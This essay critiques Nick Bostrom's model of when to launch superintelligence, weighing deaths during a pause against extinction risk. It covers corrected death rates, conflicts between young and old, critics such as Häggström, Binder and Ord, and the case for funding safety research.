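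The first half of this advice is much easier to follow than the second, because a company can speed up today, but whether it pauses later will depend on its rivals. If today's risk is 20% and developers can't pause after reaching AGI, they launch at 20% risk if they reach it at once and at about 15% if they take the five years. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, and he estimates that current leads are a few months. That might cover the first burst of progress in his scenario but probably not the year after it.

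He has many worries about the alternatives. A government moratorium with an exception for national security could move AI development into the military. An international ban might drive development into secret programmes, or require so much enforcement that it leads to totalitarianism. Computing power could accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early could make people less willing to accept one later, and a temporary one could become permanent. These are all possible, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

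He also considers what happens if researchers can test how dangerous a system is. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Testing shortens the average wait in some of his scenarios and lengthens it in others. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

### The death rate in the model

Bostrom overestimates how many people would die during a delay, which makes waiting look worse than it is. He assumes a constant death rate of 1/40 per year, which gives the right average remaining lifespan but means that 2.5% of people die every year, starting now. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population per year. The actual rate is lower because most people alive are fairly young, and most of their deaths are decades away.

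The assumed death rate can change the answer. Suppose the risk is 10% and research removes 10% of it a year. Each day of waiting then saves about 237,000 lives in expectation by making the launch safer. It also loses about 153,000, because 170,000 people die that day and a tenth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting is better. At the model's higher death rate, more than 500,000 people who would have survived the launch would die each day before it happened, so launching would be better.

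Using actual death rates raises the best delay in the basic model from zero to four or five years at a starting risk of 10%, and from eight months to about ten years at 20%. The correction matters less in the versions with discounting and a better life after launch, because impatience is another reason to launch sooner. If life after launch is twice as good, the correction raises the best delay from zero to a little over two years at a starting risk of 20%, and leaves it at zero at 10%.

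A forum estimate that valued a day's delay at around $500 million counted only the extra day people would live before a possible catastrophe. That day is a tiny part of what living people could gain or lose if superintelligence could extend lives by centuries. In that case, whether delay helps them depends mainly on how fast research lowers the risk. If the risk is 10%, death rates stay at their actual levels and every year of life counts equally, delay is worthwhile when research removes more than about 6% of the remaining risk per year. Nobody has measured that rate, and Bostrom's tables cover rates from 0% to 99%.

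### The young and the old

People of different ages should also want different launch dates. An 85-year-old has roughly a 10% chance of dying in the next year, so she would gain little by waiting a year for the risk from AI to fall from 10% to 9%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects everyone to have after a successful launch. On life expectancy alone, she has no reason to accept any risk from AI until she begins to age. If research keeps removing 10% of the risk each year, she should probably want developers to wait until she is at least 40.

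Bostrom acknowledges the conflict and argues that fairness favours the old. Many people think policy should give extra weight to the worst off, and those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait. He rejects the objection that someone who has reached 70 has had a full life, so the young have the stronger claim, which would make the best date significantly later. He replies that people may lose interest in extra years mainly when those years bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

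Better medicine could reduce the conflict by making it safer for everyone to wait. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is available now, today's risk is 50%, and the best pause is 16 months. If treatments for ageing cut death rates to the level he expects after a launch, the best pause would be more than six years, or about 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. A commenter on the forum version objected that Bostrom treats this as a side calculation and never estimates how likely such treatments are. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline, but said it had been slow so far. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and saw this as another reason to pause as late as possible.

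### Why longer lives justify more risk than higher incomes

Jones, the economist who later argued for spending heavily on AI safety, studied a similar trade-off in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best duration depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The planner accepts far more total risk if the AI also lowers death rates.

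Suppose AI would make people enormously rich, but this would make each year of life only 20% better because they already have most of what they need. Someone with ordinary attitudes to risk should accept at most a one in six chance of death in exchange (since 5/6 × 1.2 = 1). If AI would instead double her remaining years without making them any better, she should accept up to a one in two chance. Each additional luxury tends to matter less than the last, whereas an extra decade of healthy life might be nearly as valuable as the one before it.

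Bostrom and people who expect AI to bring mainly economic benefits can agree about the danger but disagree about pauses, partly because they expect different benefits. A government that expects faster growth but no great advance in medicine has a much weaker case for accepting a 10% risk of extinction, though even then a person-affecting view doesn't rule out taking the risk.

### Doubts about the 1,400 years

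Several commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought Bostrom's 1,400-year life expectancy was arbitrary. Some said he might as well have chosen a million years, which would have raised the acceptable risk to almost 100%. Bostrom agreed that he had "picked somewhat arbitrarily" but said he used the number only to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is quite high. He added that in his fuller models, even a lifespan of a billion years would not always make immediate launch the best choice.

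He is right about this. In the basic model with 10% progress a year, developers should launch when the risk is 18.6% if survivors live 1,400 years, and when it is 19.2% if they live forever. Once the potential gain in lifespan is very large, increasing it further hardly affects the best launch date, because delay and disaster both put the same gain at risk.

If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the best delay at a risk of 20% with 10% progress rises from eight months to about 11 years. The case for hurrying therefore requires much larger gains than ordinary medical progress would bring, though not lifespans of a thousand years. It also requires nearly everyone to receive the treatment. One commenter asked why Bostrom assumes they would, and it is easy to imagine a world where only the rich do.

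Another commenter objected that some outcomes are worse than death. For example, the powerful might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's calculation would count this as a success if people lived for centuries, though a long life would make their situation worse. MacAskill's worry about AI locking in poor values therefore applies to living people too, if they might still be alive long afterwards.

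### Killing 97% so that 3% can live longer

Bostrom notes that one could read the probability of doom as the expected share of people who die in the launch. A commenter used this reading to test the simple model. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97.1% of people and the other 2.9% would live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be about 40 years, the same as without a launch. If slightly fewer people died, the launch would count as an improvement under the model. The commenter thought hardly anyone would accept such a launch.

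The commenter also argued that a 97% chance of killing everyone is worse than certainly killing 97% of people, for anyone who cares even slightly about later generations, because the survivors could rebuild. The same comparison applies to the more cautious versions. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, the basic model has developers launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. Someone who finds it monstrous to kill 32% of humanity for the benefit of the rest would need a reason to think a 32% chance of killing everyone is better.

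Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years, among other things. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results were the same. He added that the killing would leave people with radically unequal lifespans, which some people object to even when everyone had an equal chance.

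The last reply seems the strongest, because in the gamble either everyone lives or everyone dies. The reply about allowing progress is more convincing as a defence of a bystander who decides not to campaign for a pause than of a company that launches the system. The company would be creating the danger, much like a surgeon who operates on a patient who has refused.

### What living people want

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his views about AI, writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper shocked him. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he turns 65. He thinks most people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. If asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects people would typically find the question absurd rather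 than answer 95%, or even 1%.

Häggström has no survey to support this, and people might dismiss the question because they don't believe in the reward. Patients accept dangerous operations when the benefit is clear. But if people don't want to live for centuries, or don't want it enough to risk everyone's life, then a policy meant to benefit living people should take that into account. Häggström regards overriding their preferences for the sake of longer lives as paternalistic. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

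A count of life years can also miss what parents want for their children. Bostrom expects such preferences roughly to cancel out, because a grandmother who would benefit from an early launch may prefer a later one for her grandson's sake, while he may want an early one for hers. That is plausible for relatives who are alive at the same time. But many people also hope for grandchildren who haven't been born yet, and nothing cancels that out, since an early launch does nothing for relatives who have already died.

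Bostrom told a commenter with similar objections that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, and would not endorse it all things considered. He thought it could be one part of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament", and that ethics may be complicated enough for philosophers to study one part at a time. He added that analysing the trade-offs doesn't settle who should make the decision, just as a doctor can explain the risks of surgery but the patient chooses whether to have it.

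Häggström calls the paper's own version of this disclaimer a "deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom is responsible for publishing the argument for speed first and leaving the argument about future generations for a later time that may never come. A disclaimer can get lost as a paper spreads. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the abstract, which mentions the person-affecting stance in passing and doesn't say that Bostrom would not endorse it overall. But this criticism is about how Bostrom presented the argument for speed, and a neartermist still needs to answer the argument itself.

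### What changes when later generations count

"Astronomical Waste" (2003) reaches the opposite conclusion because it measures the loss from delay against the whole future. If civilisation could spread through space and last a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose about 1% of that time. A delay that long would therefore be worth it if it raised the chance of achieving that future by one percentage point. In this argument, the people who die during the delay count for very little compared with everyone who could live later.

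That calculation assumes that nothing else wipes out humanity during the delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) drops this assumption and compares the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with the other dangers it could help prevent. Waiting is then worthwhile only while safety research raises the chance of a successful launch faster than those dangers raise the chance that humanity ends first. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole.

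Ord's estimates can show how much longer someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait for superintelligence than someone who counts only living people. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Together, that is about 3.4% a century, or 0.034% a year, less than a twentieth of the yearly death rate among people now alive. Suppose superintelligence would remove those dangers, and research cuts the remaining risk from superintelligence itself by 10% each year. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should then wait until that risk falls to about 0.3%, which takes about 33 years if it starts at 10%. In Bostrom's basic model, with actual death rates, someone who counts only living people should wait four or five years.

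Binder also points out that selfish actors should accept more risk than is good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. If a new technique lowers the risk from 40% to 20%, a developer who would have waited at 40% might launch.

Caring a little about future generations can lengthen the delay a lot. The commenter who found the typo reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. In every case in Bostrom's first table of delays, people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy would wait at least four years, and those willing to give up half would wait at least 28.

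At the death rate in the model, nearly a quarter of the people alive today would die during those 11 years, so giving up 10% is less modest than it sounds. Some of them would reasonably object that they were bearing the losses from other people's generosity. Even so, a person can prefer a long delay without being a strong longtermist, just as a donor can put AI safety ahead of bednets without counting 10¹⁶ future lives.

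### Deciding how much to spend and when to launch

Someone persuaded by Bostrom's argument can still want governments to spend enormous sums on AI safety, because a larger budget lets researchers achieve more before a given launch date. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and extra money lets researchers cut the remaining risk by 50% a year instead of 10%. In the version of the model with risk aversion, the best delay falls from 8.4 years to 3.6, and the risk at launch falls from 21% to 4%. In the basic model, average life expectancy rises from about 910 years to about 1,230.

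Anyone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing should be especially keen to fund safety research. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 14 years to the average person's life expectancy if survivors would live another 1,400 years, but less than five months if they would live another 40. An accelerationist who looks forward to immortality but opposes funding safety research is neglecting the cheapest way to improve her own chances, provided the research works.

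More money cannot always shorten safety research, though. Even if governments hire many more researchers, it may take several years to find out whether a system stays reliable as people give it more responsibility. A large budget would help make those years productive, but living people would still have to decide whether the extra safety was worth the deaths in the meantime.
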